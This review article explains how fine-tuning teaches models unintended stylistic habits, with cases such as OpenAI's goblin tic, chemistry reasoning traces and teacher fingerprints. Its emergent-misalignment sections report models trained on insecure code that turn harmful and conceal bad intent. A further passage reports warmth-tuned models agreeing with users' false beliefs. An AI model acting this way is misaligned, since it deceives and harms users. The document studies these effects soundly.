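# Spurious stylistic features learned alongside intended skills during fine-tuning

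## What does it mean for a model to learn a style along with a skill?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on examples of a task so that it does the task better or more reliably. People choose the examples to teach a skill, such as solving equations or writing code, but the examples always share other properties too. They may all come from one author, open with the same phrase or have the same length. The model usually learns some of these properties along with the skill, and then shows them where nobody wanted them.

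### The training stages

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers first pretrain the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. A pretrained model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book).

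In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example conversations, each with a prompt and a good answer, and continue training the model to predict the answers token by token. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, has the same form as in pretraining, except that developers usually leave the prompt out of it, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions. It learns every part of the answer, because the number that solves a problem and the language of the sentence around it both consist of tokens to predict. Many conversations also begin with a system prompt, a message in which the developer tells the model how to behave before the user types anything. One textbook's example tells the model to talk like a pirate.

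Much of the research uses a lightweight form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction, W′ = W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices with few entries and γ is a fixed scale. For GPT-3, this could cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. Results from LoRA may carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, since Thinking Machines found that the two perform alike on small and medium-sized instruction datasets. However, that comparison measured loss, so it gives no direct evidence on whether both methods teach the same incidental habits.

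SFT is seldom the last stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks something such as a maths result. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that SFT updates the model token by token towards one given answer, whereas training on human preferences relies on a judgement of the whole response.

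Developers commonly test a model on held-back examples of the same kind as its training data. A habit that fits the training data perfectly will look correct on such a test. To expose the habit, developers need an out-of-distribution prompt, which is a kind of prompt absent from the fine-tuning data, such as a request for travel advice when the model was fine-tuned only on sums.

### Maths answers in Spanish capitals

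In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that makes the problem easy to see. They took GSM8K, a collection of short school maths problems with worked solutions, and had GPT-4o rewrite every solution in Spanish and in capital letters, leaving the problems in English. A judge model then rated each rewritten solution for correctness, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 90 out of 100. In one example, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the worked solution gives the total as 72 "CLIPS EN TOTAL EN ABRIL Y MAYO".

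Suppose a trainer wants a model to learn to write in capitals, but not in Spanish, from data that contain both traits. (The choice is arbitrary, and Tan and colleagues also tested the reverse.) Training on the data without any countermeasure produces a naive fine-tune, the usual baseline in this research. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 this way and gave it 100 random prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. A judge model decided whether each reply was in Spanish and whether it was in capitals. The naive fine-tune had learned both traits and carried them over to these unrelated prompts.

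A smaller replication with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using LoRA and 2,000 examples, suggests how closely the style and the skill are linked. Under a neutral system prompt not used in training, 2 per cent of the naive fine-tune's answers were in all-caps English, and almost none were in lower-case Spanish.

The training data were equally consistent with a narrower rule, that maths problems call for Spanish capitals and everything else for normal English, but the models generalised the style more widely. Tan and colleagues had made the dataset to test a remedy in which prompts include an instruction to show the unwanted trait during training and omit it afterwards. This largely separated the style from the skill.

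The sample answers also keep GSM8K's formatting, which repeats each calculation inside double angle brackets and puts four hash signs before the final number. Tan and colleagues had no reason to score these features and didn't. In real datasets too, a trainer might name two incidental features when the examples contain several more.

### When is a feature spurious?

Here, a feature is a property of the training data, such as capital letters, and a trait is the tendency the model acquires from it, such as answering in capitals. A feature is spurious when the skill does not need it and it accompanies the skill only because of how the data was made. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) use "spurious" in much the same sense in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, for a correlation that holds only because of the process that produced a particular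 dataset.

By that test, both Spanish and capitals are spurious in the maths data, since nobody needs either to add 48 and 24. But if a company used the same data to build a maths tutor for schools in Mexico, Spanish would be part of the job and only the capitals would be spurious.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found the same dependence on purpose across machine learning. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, but very few of the 65 papers Bell and Wang began with relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a person doing the task would not have used it, or because it did social harm. A correlation can be objectionable on some of these grounds and not others. Answering in capitalized Spanish is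 irrelevant to arithmetic, and a human teacher would hardly answer an English question that way, but it does little harm. A political slant that a model absorbs from a corpus of financial advice, one of the cases that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues study, is objectionable mainly because of the harm it does.

In actual products, whether a tone counts as a defect depends on what the developer is selling. Lambert compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to stop overthinking it and the other begins with sympathy, but both give nearly the same advice, which is to practise and then rest. In an appendix to the RLHF Book, Lambert argues that style has value in itself and cites the Llama 3 Instruct models. Their succinct and clever style is the accepted explanation for their very high scores on Arena, a site where people compare models'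 answers.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a more cautious approach to training a production chat model. Its developers track response length, formatting, emoji and stock phrases such as "I feel like" throughout training, so that none of these rises merely because it accompanies higher ratings. Each of these "artifact features" is a function that takes the conversation and the reply and returns yes or no, or a number, so the method covers only features that a developer has already thought to measure.

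The line between style and skill is also not always clear. Base models that learn to write out long reasoning through reinforcement learning on maths problems then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, even though long reasoning looks like a matter of format. This improvement is one reason Lambert rejects the view that training after pretraining is superficial. A trainer who treats length as a spurious feature could remove some of the model's reasoning.

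### How the data mix things together

What a model can learn from a dataset depends on how features are combined across its examples. In the Spanish-and-capitals data, every example has both traits, so the data contains no evidence that they can occur separately.

Mixed traits appear in different examples of one dataset. Tan and colleagues made such a set by answering half of the GSM8K problems in Spanish and half in French. A model naively fine-tuned on this set answered the UltraChat prompts in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent, roughly the training mixture. A trainer who doesn't want the Spanish can delete that half of the data, but co-occurring traits can't be separated this way because they appear in the same examples.

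A stylistic feature can also occur in the prompts and be specific to one source. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many smaller datasets, which were made for different purposes and have prompts worded in different ways. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released the model's full training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85 per cent of those appearances come from a single coding dataset. Formal vocabulary therefore predicts code, and Tülu 3 sometimes answers a formally worded question with a program the user didn't ask for.

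Constant capitals are a habit that appears whatever the user asks, so a handful of unrelated prompts will expose it. Unrequested code depends on a trigger, which is a feature of the prompt that sets off a learned behaviour whether or not the behaviour fits the request. Here the trigger is formal wording, and the code is a fault only because the request doesn't call for it. To expose a trigger, a tester has to keep the question fixed while varying its surface features, including the one that matters.

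### Shortcut learning, and what free text changes

Researchers knew a version of this problem well before chat models existed. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many separate cases under one name. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach because it learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved. Shape and position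 both separated the training pictures, so nothing in them indicated which rule the network was meant to learn. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem formally for classifiers. Each training input x has a class label y and an attribute a, such as a grassy background, that does not determine the label. The spurious correlation, written ⟨y, a⟩, is the association between the two. Each pair (y, a) defines a group of examples. A model that relies on the attribute a can have a good average score and still do badly on its worst group, for instance cows on sand. Several classical remedies give that group more weight.

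This scheme fits free text badly. In the cow pictures, the attribute is part of the input, and the model uses it to predict the label. In the maths data, the unwanted attribute is part of the answer the model is trained to produce. A classifier that relies on grass has not learned what a cow is, but the naive fine-tune can get its sums right while writing in capitals, and a test that marks only the final number will not detect the capitals. The maths data also has only one group, Spanish with capitals, when the two traits co-occur in every example, so there is no minority of English answers in normal case to measure or weight more heavily.

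Triggers are closer to the old pattern, since a feature of the input again predicts the response. Murray and colleagues still see a difference. In classical work, researchers can usually say which features should decide the label, but fine-tuning data show that a behaviour should occur and rarely show where it should stop. For example, nobody has listed every question that should be answered with code. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use the older term "shortcut learning" for a model that takes on an unwanted persona during fine-tuning.

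### Emergent misalignment

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues mainly have in mind the persona seen in research on emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. After fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed task, such as writing code with hidden security holes, a model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by promoting anti-human views. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. Few people would call this a style, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see the same structure in it. In their reading, every insecure program in the data also carries the persona of someone concealing bad intent, and the model learns that persona along with the programming. Researchers have tested several remedies for unwanted traits on emergent misalignment but not on tone or formatting,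 so any success there is only indirect evidence that the remedies would work on style.

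## What unintended habits have models been shown to pick up?

Researchers planted the Spanish capitals, so they knew what to look for. Commercial models have also picked up habits that their developers didn't intend. The best-documented example is the frequent mention of goblins by several OpenAI models.

### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's answers asked for those words to be included. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

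The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This personality added a system prompt asking for a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension" through language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", which made mentions nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

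The Nerdy prompt invites some whimsy, but mentions of creatures had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was the cause. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward that stood out was the one designed to encourage the Nerdy style, which scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it.

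OpenAI describes a loop that could spread such a tic further. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's outputs as SFT examples, which makes the tic more likely still. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so a word count alone cannot identify one.

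OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured mentioning creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with a Nerdy personality.

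For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The public saw the ban before the explanation. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that it appeared twice in a prompt OpenAI had posted on GitHub earlier the same week.

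### How much of this was SFT?

The habit of using creature words began in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI suspects that SFT on the model's own outputs spread it. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. OpenAI measured the reward's preference for creature words and the parallel rise in their use with and without the Nerdy prompt. The claim that the reward caused the rise is a well-supported inference.

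OpenAI's only evidence that SFT contributed is that creature words appear in the SFT data. It reports no comparison between a model trained on those data and one trained on a cleaned copy. Reinforcement learning alone could explain the rise outside the Nerdy prompt, because a model uses the same weights whatever the prompt, and training under one prompt can change its answers under another. GPT-5.5 doesn't settle whether SFT contributed, because it began training before OpenAI had traced the problem to either the reward or the data. The size of the problem is hard to judge from a figure like 175 per cent, which is a relative rise and could start from a very low base.

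Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether SFT alone can spread such a habit by deliberately putting goblins in the training data. They instructed a small model, Qwen3-4B, to include a goblin in every answer to 10,000 user prompts from the Tülu 3 data, and kept only the answers that did. One of these answers, to a question about the time in Perth, mentions the ancient wisdom of the goblins.

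Zhao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two models on these answers, replacing the goblin instruction with the generic system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Under that prompt, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of its answers. It averaged 50.5 per cent under other system prompts that were not used in training, one of which was the Codex ban on creature talk. The figures for Qwen3-4B were 56.0 and 39.4 per cent.

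Other training prompts gave very different results. Averaged over three of them, goblins appeared in 63.8 per cent of answers under the training prompt and only 0.4 per cent elsewhere. Training with the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt also confined the habit to that prompt, with a gap of about 62 percentage points. The habit was no longer confined when Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt. After that first round, goblins appeared in about 46 per cent of answers elsewhere, and a second round under one of the three prompts raised this to 68 per cent.

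SFT can spread a stylistic tic well beyond the prompt that accompanied it in training, as OpenAI suspects. How far the tic spreads depends on which system prompts accompany the reused outputs, which OpenAI does not report, and on what the model has already learned. The experiment is an extreme version of the real case, since it used small models and every training answer mentioned a goblin.

With open models, researchers can compare the training data with the model before and after fine-tuning, but outsiders can seldom study commercial models this closely. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. Developers also change models without renaming them. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September and replaced it three days later, under the same name, with a version meant to repeat itself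 less. Even older habits have uncertain origins. Juzek and Ward, whose 2024 work the review covers, identified 21 words that had become overrepresented in scientific abstracts. They suspected training on human preferences but could not settle the mechanism.

### A chemistry model that stopped saying "wait"

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some often interrupt themselves with phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues measured what happened to this backtracking when they taught Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions (*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, 2026).

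The teacher, a larger model called Kimi K3, received 40,000 reactions with their recorded products and briefly explained each one under fixed headings such as reaction type and mechanism. The student, Qwen3-8B, trained on these explanations as though they were its own reasoning, each followed by the correct product. Aneesh and colleagues then counted matches to a fixed list of backtracking phrases. The last row of the table shows the student after two further stages of training on its own outputs.

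| Text | Traces with any backtracking | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on test reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 | 1.2% |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 10.6% | 0.23 | – |
| Student after SFT | 12.6% | 0.27 | 31.0% |
| Student after self-training | 14.6% | 0.33 | 42.8% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B's outputs averaged 3,934 tokens and contained an estimated 47 backtracking phrases each. After SFT, most outputs contained none, and the model's rate of backtracking phrases almost exactly matched that of its training data. Training the model on its own outputs barely changed the rate.

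After SFT, the student still got 69 per cent of the test reactions wrong. Only 12.6 per cent of its traces contained any backtracking phrases, so at least four in five of its wrong answers had none. It therefore seems unlikely that the student backtracked so rarely just because it had learned some chemistry and had less to be unsure about. Aneesh and colleagues suspect that the borrowed style also made the student's reasoning less robust.

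The measurement is rough. The list includes words such as "actually" and "instead", which often have nothing to do with changing one's mind, and nobody has yet checked the counts against human judgement. Aneesh and colleagues also trained each version only once. Still, the drop is more than fortyfold, so it would remain large even if the counts were considerably wrong, and the untrained model scores 6.2 per 1,000 tokens even with "wait" excluded.

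It is less clear where the style came from than that it transferred. Kimi K3 had the correct product available as it wrote, so there was little cause for hesitation, and its instructions asked for a concise explanation of 150 to 300 words. Aneesh and colleagues did not separate these two causes. The student may have learned a style specific to this dataset, which may differ from how Kimi K3 reasons when it has a problem to solve.

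### Sentence patterns that identify the teacher

Students can also inherit habits that few readers would notice. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to identify, from a finished model's answers alone, which other model had written its training data. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "Let me start" became verb, pronoun, verb, and counted sequences of three to five tags. This discards most of the subject matter but keeps the grammar, punctuation and formatting marks.

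The teachers' styles differ visibly even on simple arithmetic problems. One problem describes 18 vases of nine flowers, a third of which hold three wilted flowers each, and asks how many flowers are still fresh. All three models answer 144, but GPT-OSS-120B writes in clipped notes ("Thus answer: 144 fresh flowers"), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lists numbered steps under headings, and Qwen-3-8B uses a conversational style with repeated use of "let me".

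Jang and colleagues trained 19 small student models on maths answers and 19 on conversations, each using the output of one of these three teachers. A fourth model, Gemma-3-27B-it, was not used as a teacher and served as a decoy. The researchers identified the ten most distinctive patterns of each of the four models and checked how often the students used them on questions outside their training data. The students consistently favoured their own teacher's patterns.

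The teachers had originally generated their answers at different settings for randomness, which might have left traces of its own. To check, Jang and colleagues generated the maths answers again at common settings and retrained the students. They scored each student by

I = Δ_T − (the average of Δ_k over the other three candidates),

where Δ_k is the amount by which training reduced the distance between the student's patterns and candidate k's, and T is the true teacher. A positive score means that the student moved towards its own teacher more than towards the rest. All 19 scores were positive, and every student moved furthest towards its true teacher. The mean was 0.163, against 0.167 with the original settings, so the settings explain very little of the effect.

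Part of the signature is formatting. When Jang and colleagues removed the markup, none of Llama's ten leading patterns survived unchanged, although phrases such as "Step 1: Define" remained. Nine of Qwen's ten survived on both sets of maths questions.

These patterns can last well beyond SFT. Jang and colleagues examined 12 public models that various groups had made by further training students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly with reinforcement learning. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, including ten whose later training used no new R1 answers. But it can only choose from a given list of candidates, and it does much worse when the list includes close relatives of the true teacher. Enough further SFT on another model's answers can also hide the original source, so failing to find a teacher's patterns doesn't prove that a model never learned from that teacher.

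### Why task scores gave no warning

All of these habits appeared in the fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5's SFT examples mentioned the creatures, Kimi K3's traces contained no second-guessing, and the teachers' answers used distinctive phrases. Nobody intended to teach these habits, except in the experiment where Zhao and colleagues deliberately added the goblins.

Ordinary measures of success did not reveal these habits either. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a collapsing evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. The chemistry student's accuracy rose from 1.2 to 31.0 per cent while its backtracking almost disappeared.

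Fine-tuning can make a model's answers worse without lowering its benchmark scores. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, in 2026 work that Wu and colleagues review, deliberately fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. As a side effect, the models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models agreed with users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks held up.

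## Why can next-token training not tell the skill from the style?

SFT applies the same loss to every token of every training answer. The loss depends on the prompt, the answer so far and the next token, but not on why that token is there. A trainer who wants the model to learn the arithmetic but not the capital letters can't specify this in the ordinary loss.

### The loss and its gradient

Let x be the prompt and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the training answer. A model with weights θ assigns a probability to each of these tokens in turn, and the loss on the example is

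L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

With natural logarithms, a token that the model expects with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 nats to the loss, and a token with probability 0.05 adds 3.0. In *VCORE*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide the sum by the length of the answer and point out that weighting tokens equally assumes that they are all equally informative and reliable.

Training changes the weights so as to reduce this loss, and the change begins at the model's output scores. At each position the model computes a score z_v for every token v in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, p_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u). If y is the correct token, the loss at that position is −z_y + log Σᵤ exp(z_u), and its derivatives are

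∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂z_v = p_v for every other token v.

A training step moves against the derivative. It pushes the correct token's score up with strength 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives that token, and pushes each rival's score down in proportion to the rival's probability. Suppose that in the maths solutions in Spanish capitals, the model gives the correct token "72" a probability of 0.4 and, two words later, gives the correct token "CLIPS" the same probability. Both scores are pushed up with strength 0.6, because the formula contains only the probability and not whether the token is part of the result or the presentation. The pushes then pass back through the network. Their effect on the weights depends on the activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the text, which aren't labelled as skill or style either.

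### A worked example

A hypothetical answer has 200 tokens. Before fine-tuning, the model gives a probability of 0.4 to each of the 20 tokens that carry the solution, 0.9 to each of the 150 tokens of familiar phrasing, and 0.05 to each of the 30 tokens in a style it rarely uses.

| Part of the answer | Tokens | Probability of each | Loss (nats) | Share of loss | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
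| Solution | 20 | 0.4 | 18.3 | 15% | 12.0 |
| Familiar phrasing | 150 | 0.9 | 15.8 | 13% | 15.0 |
| Unfamiliar style | 30 | 0.05 | 89.9 | 72% | 28.5 |

Phrasing and style together account for 85 per cent of the loss and 78 per cent of the push. Their share of the push is smaller because the push on a token cannot exceed 1, while its loss has no upper limit. Suppose training raises the probability of each of the 30 unfamiliar tokens to 0.9 and changes nothing else. The loss drops from 124.0 to 37.3 nats, a fall of 70 per cent, but the model is no better at the problem. The solution now accounts for about half of the loss, so the style affects training less once the model has learned it, but by then the weights already encode the habit.

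Loss is also spread unevenly across the tokens of real answers. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured the loss of each token in maths solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Before training, the student's loss was below 0.1 nats on about 55 per cent of the tokens, and most of the training signal came from a long tail of high-loss tokens. Typical words in that tail, such as "Perhaps" and "Another", had an average loss of 3.5 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 3 per cent. The invented figure of 0.05 is therefore not extreme for words of this kind.

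Li and colleagues classify these words as key reasoning tokens rather than style, but the distinction is hard to draw, because "perhaps" may introduce a new approach to the problem or may be a verbal habit. When Li and colleagues deleted random steps from the solutions and retrained the students, those of another teacher, gpt-oss-120b, got much worse, while those of DeepSeek-R1 did almost as well as before and improved on some tests. Some of DeepSeek-R1's steps evidently contributed little, yet the ordinary loss would have given their tokens the same weight as all the others.

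### Two rules that fit the same data

Even if most of the loss came from the solution, the data might not determine when the model should use the style, so the imbalance in the example isn't the root of the problem.

The maths data in Spanish capitals fit both the rule "always write in Spanish capitals" and the rule "write in Spanish capitals only for maths". Models that follow different rules can assign identical probabilities to every token in the training data, and so have identical losses. Ten times as many maths problems would not separate them. The data would identify the rule only if they included a case where the two rules disagree, such as a travel question answered in ordinary English.

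The outcome then depends on the model's starting point and on the path that training takes from there. A toy model, again invented, makes this concrete. Let the log-odds of a style token over its plain alternative be

s = s₀ + b + wm,

where m is the strength of an internal signal for maths, equal to 1 on maths prompts and 0 on all others. The number b represents a general habit and w a habit tied to maths. Both start at zero, and s₀ puts the style token at a probability of 0.05. The derivative of the loss is p − 1 with respect to b and (p − 1)m with respect to w. Since m is 1 throughout the training data, gradient descent raises b and w by equal amounts. By the time the style token reaches 0.95 on maths prompts, b supplies half of the shift, and that half is enough to bring the token to 0.5 on every other prompt.

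If the maths signal were three times as strong, w would supply nine-tenths of the shift and the probability elsewhere would be only about 9 per cent. So the style leaks less when the model already represented the context strongly before fine-tuning. A language model has many such signals and combines them in far more complicated ways, but its fine-tuning also starts from what it learned in pretraining.

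Tan and colleagues used languages to show the effect of the starting point. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German under the system prompt "You are Alice." and in Spanish under "You are Bob." Then they trained it on German answers alone, always with the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish under the Bob prompt. When they skipped the first stage and gave the original model the same German answers with the same Alice prompt, it answered in German under the Bob prompt too. The earlier Spanish training cannot explain this difference by itself, because a third run kept the first stage but put the German answers under "You are a helpful assistant.", and the model then switched to German under the Bob prompt. For the new training to affect only the Alice prompt, the model had to be answering in German under that prompt already.

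In a study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues found that they could predict a model's alignment scores on test questions after fine-tuning from its activations on the same questions before fine-tuning. They also varied the learning schedule in search of a different solution, but found no strong run that stayed better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. Narrow solutions may exist, but changing the schedule did not find one.

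Tan and colleagues mention two possible reasons why models so often learn the general rule, but their experiments test neither. One, for which they cite 2025 work by Turner and colleagues, is that the broad solution is more "stable". The other is a process like grokking, in which a network that has memorised its examples later switches to a general rule. The general rule may also be simpler, since a model that applies it everywhere needs no machinery for recognising when to apply it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites findings by Turner, Soligo and their colleagues that emergent misalignment appears even when fine-tuning can make only a rank-1 change, the smallest kind that LoRA allows. This is compatible with the simplicity explanation, but proper support would require a comparison with the change needed for a narrow trait. The same paper says it is still contested why models learn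 the general rule. They do not always learn it, since under some training prompts the goblins that Zhao and colleagues planted hardly appeared anywhere else.

### The curator as a common cause

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the same problem in causal terms. The intent of the dataset's curator causes both the task T and a persona S that influences every example. In the insecure-code data, a single request for subtle, hidden vulnerabilities produced both the flawed programs and the persona that conceals the flaws. T and S are therefore correlated in the data, although neither causes the other.

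To explain why the persona then turns up in unrelated conversations, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write the model's answer y to a prompt x as a sum over the personas p that it might adopt:

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x).

Before fine-tuning, the second factor varies sensibly with the prompt. A question about software security evokes a security engineer, and a child's question evokes a teacher. According to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, fine-tuning moves this factor towards S for every prompt, including those unlike anything in the data. The equation doesn't require this, because a model that adopted S only for coding prompts would also satisfy it and fit the data equally well. The account therefore assumes that the model learns the general rule, but doesn't explain why.

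Its second part says more about how training favours the persona. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split the gradient from example i into a spurious part and a task part:

gᵢ = αᵢA + (μ + ξᵢ).

The matrix A is the same for every example and only its size αᵢ varies, because the persona always requires the same kind of change. The task part has a constant average μ and a remainder ξᵢ that differs between examples. For example, one program may have a database flaw and another a password written into the code. Over 10,000 examples, the persona's contributions add up 10,000-fold, while independent remainders partly cancel and grow only about 100-fold. Capitals would behave like the persona, since every answer requires them while the numbers change.

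The average task part μ also adds up, so the argument needs one more assumption, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call "spurious means surprising". They split the loss into −log p(T) for the task and −log p(S | T) for the persona given the task. A pretrained model can already program to some extent, so the task is moderately probable. The persona is improbable given the task, because nothing about programming makes hidden malice likely. The derivative p − 1 has a magnitude close to 1 for improbable tokens, so the persona ends up with the larger gradient.

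But a feature can be spurious without being surprising. A formal tone that the model already uses would produce almost no gradient, however irrelevant it was to the skill. A skill that the model lacks may also be as surprising as any persona. If the solution tokens in the invented answer also started at 0.05, their total push would rise from 12 to 19. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues present the split as a modelling assumption. Their method for blocking the persona relies on it, and they don't expect the method to find features that aren't surprising.

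### The same insecure code for a class

In their 2025 work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that the user had asked for, for instance to show students what vulnerable programs look like. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that this was because the request explained the insecure answers without implying bad intent. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see the result as support for their account, interpreting it to mean that a different curator had supplied a harmless educator persona.

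*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers were the same in both datasets and only the users' messages differed, although the change has also been described as one in how the code was generated. If the programs are identical, the persona cannot come from the programs alone. A hidden flaw suggests malice when the user wanted working code, and obedience when the user wanted a flawed example. In the loss, only the prompt x changes. The new prompt makes the same tokens more probable, so training pushes the model toward them less strongly. The result therefore supports the idea that surprise drives the spread more clearly than it supports the idea that a curator's character passes into the data.

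When Dubiński and colleagues then retested such models, GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard eight questions. But when they wrapped the questions in a note about preparing class materials, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even though the note said that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. Models trained on secure code still gave almost no misaligned answers with the same note. Tan and colleagues got a similar result by telling the model "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", which had no such effect on the original model.

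A kindly educator persona would not explain this. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned the bad behaviour and tied it to the classroom cue, which every training prompt contained. That is the narrower of the two rules that fit the data. GPT-4o gave only 0.3 per cent misaligned answers under the same note, so even models from one developer can differ in which rule they learn. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that scores for emergent misalignment shift substantially when another judge or threshold is applied to the same answers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The contrast with the secure-code models is more reliable, since the same judges scored both.

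### Which tokens change?

Earlier researchers looked for style in the tokens that fine-tuning changes. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model, Llama-2-chat, answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. They then checked how the untuned Llama-2 ranked each token given the same preceding text. The token was the untuned model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the beginning of "Remember", along with words used in refusals. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model to sound like an assistant and that its knowledge comes from pretraining.

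The method tends to understate the effect of tuning because the untuned model ranks each token given the tuned model's preceding text. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", the untuned model can often continue correctly by itself. A single changed token may have improved the whole rest of the answer, but the method still counts it as one token.

The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, tested this possibility on models trained by reinforcement learning on maths. More than 83 per cent of positions had almost the same probabilities as before training, and with one training method more than 98 per cent did. When the team replaced a small fraction of the tokens in the untrained model's solutions with the trained model's choices, accuracy climbed towards the trained model's level. A similarly small number of replacements in the other direction reduced the trained model's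 accuracy to its level before training. A rare change is therefore not necessarily superficial. The team also could not identify the important positions from the word alone, because "the" was among the most frequent words at strongly changed positions but hardly changed in most places where it occurred.

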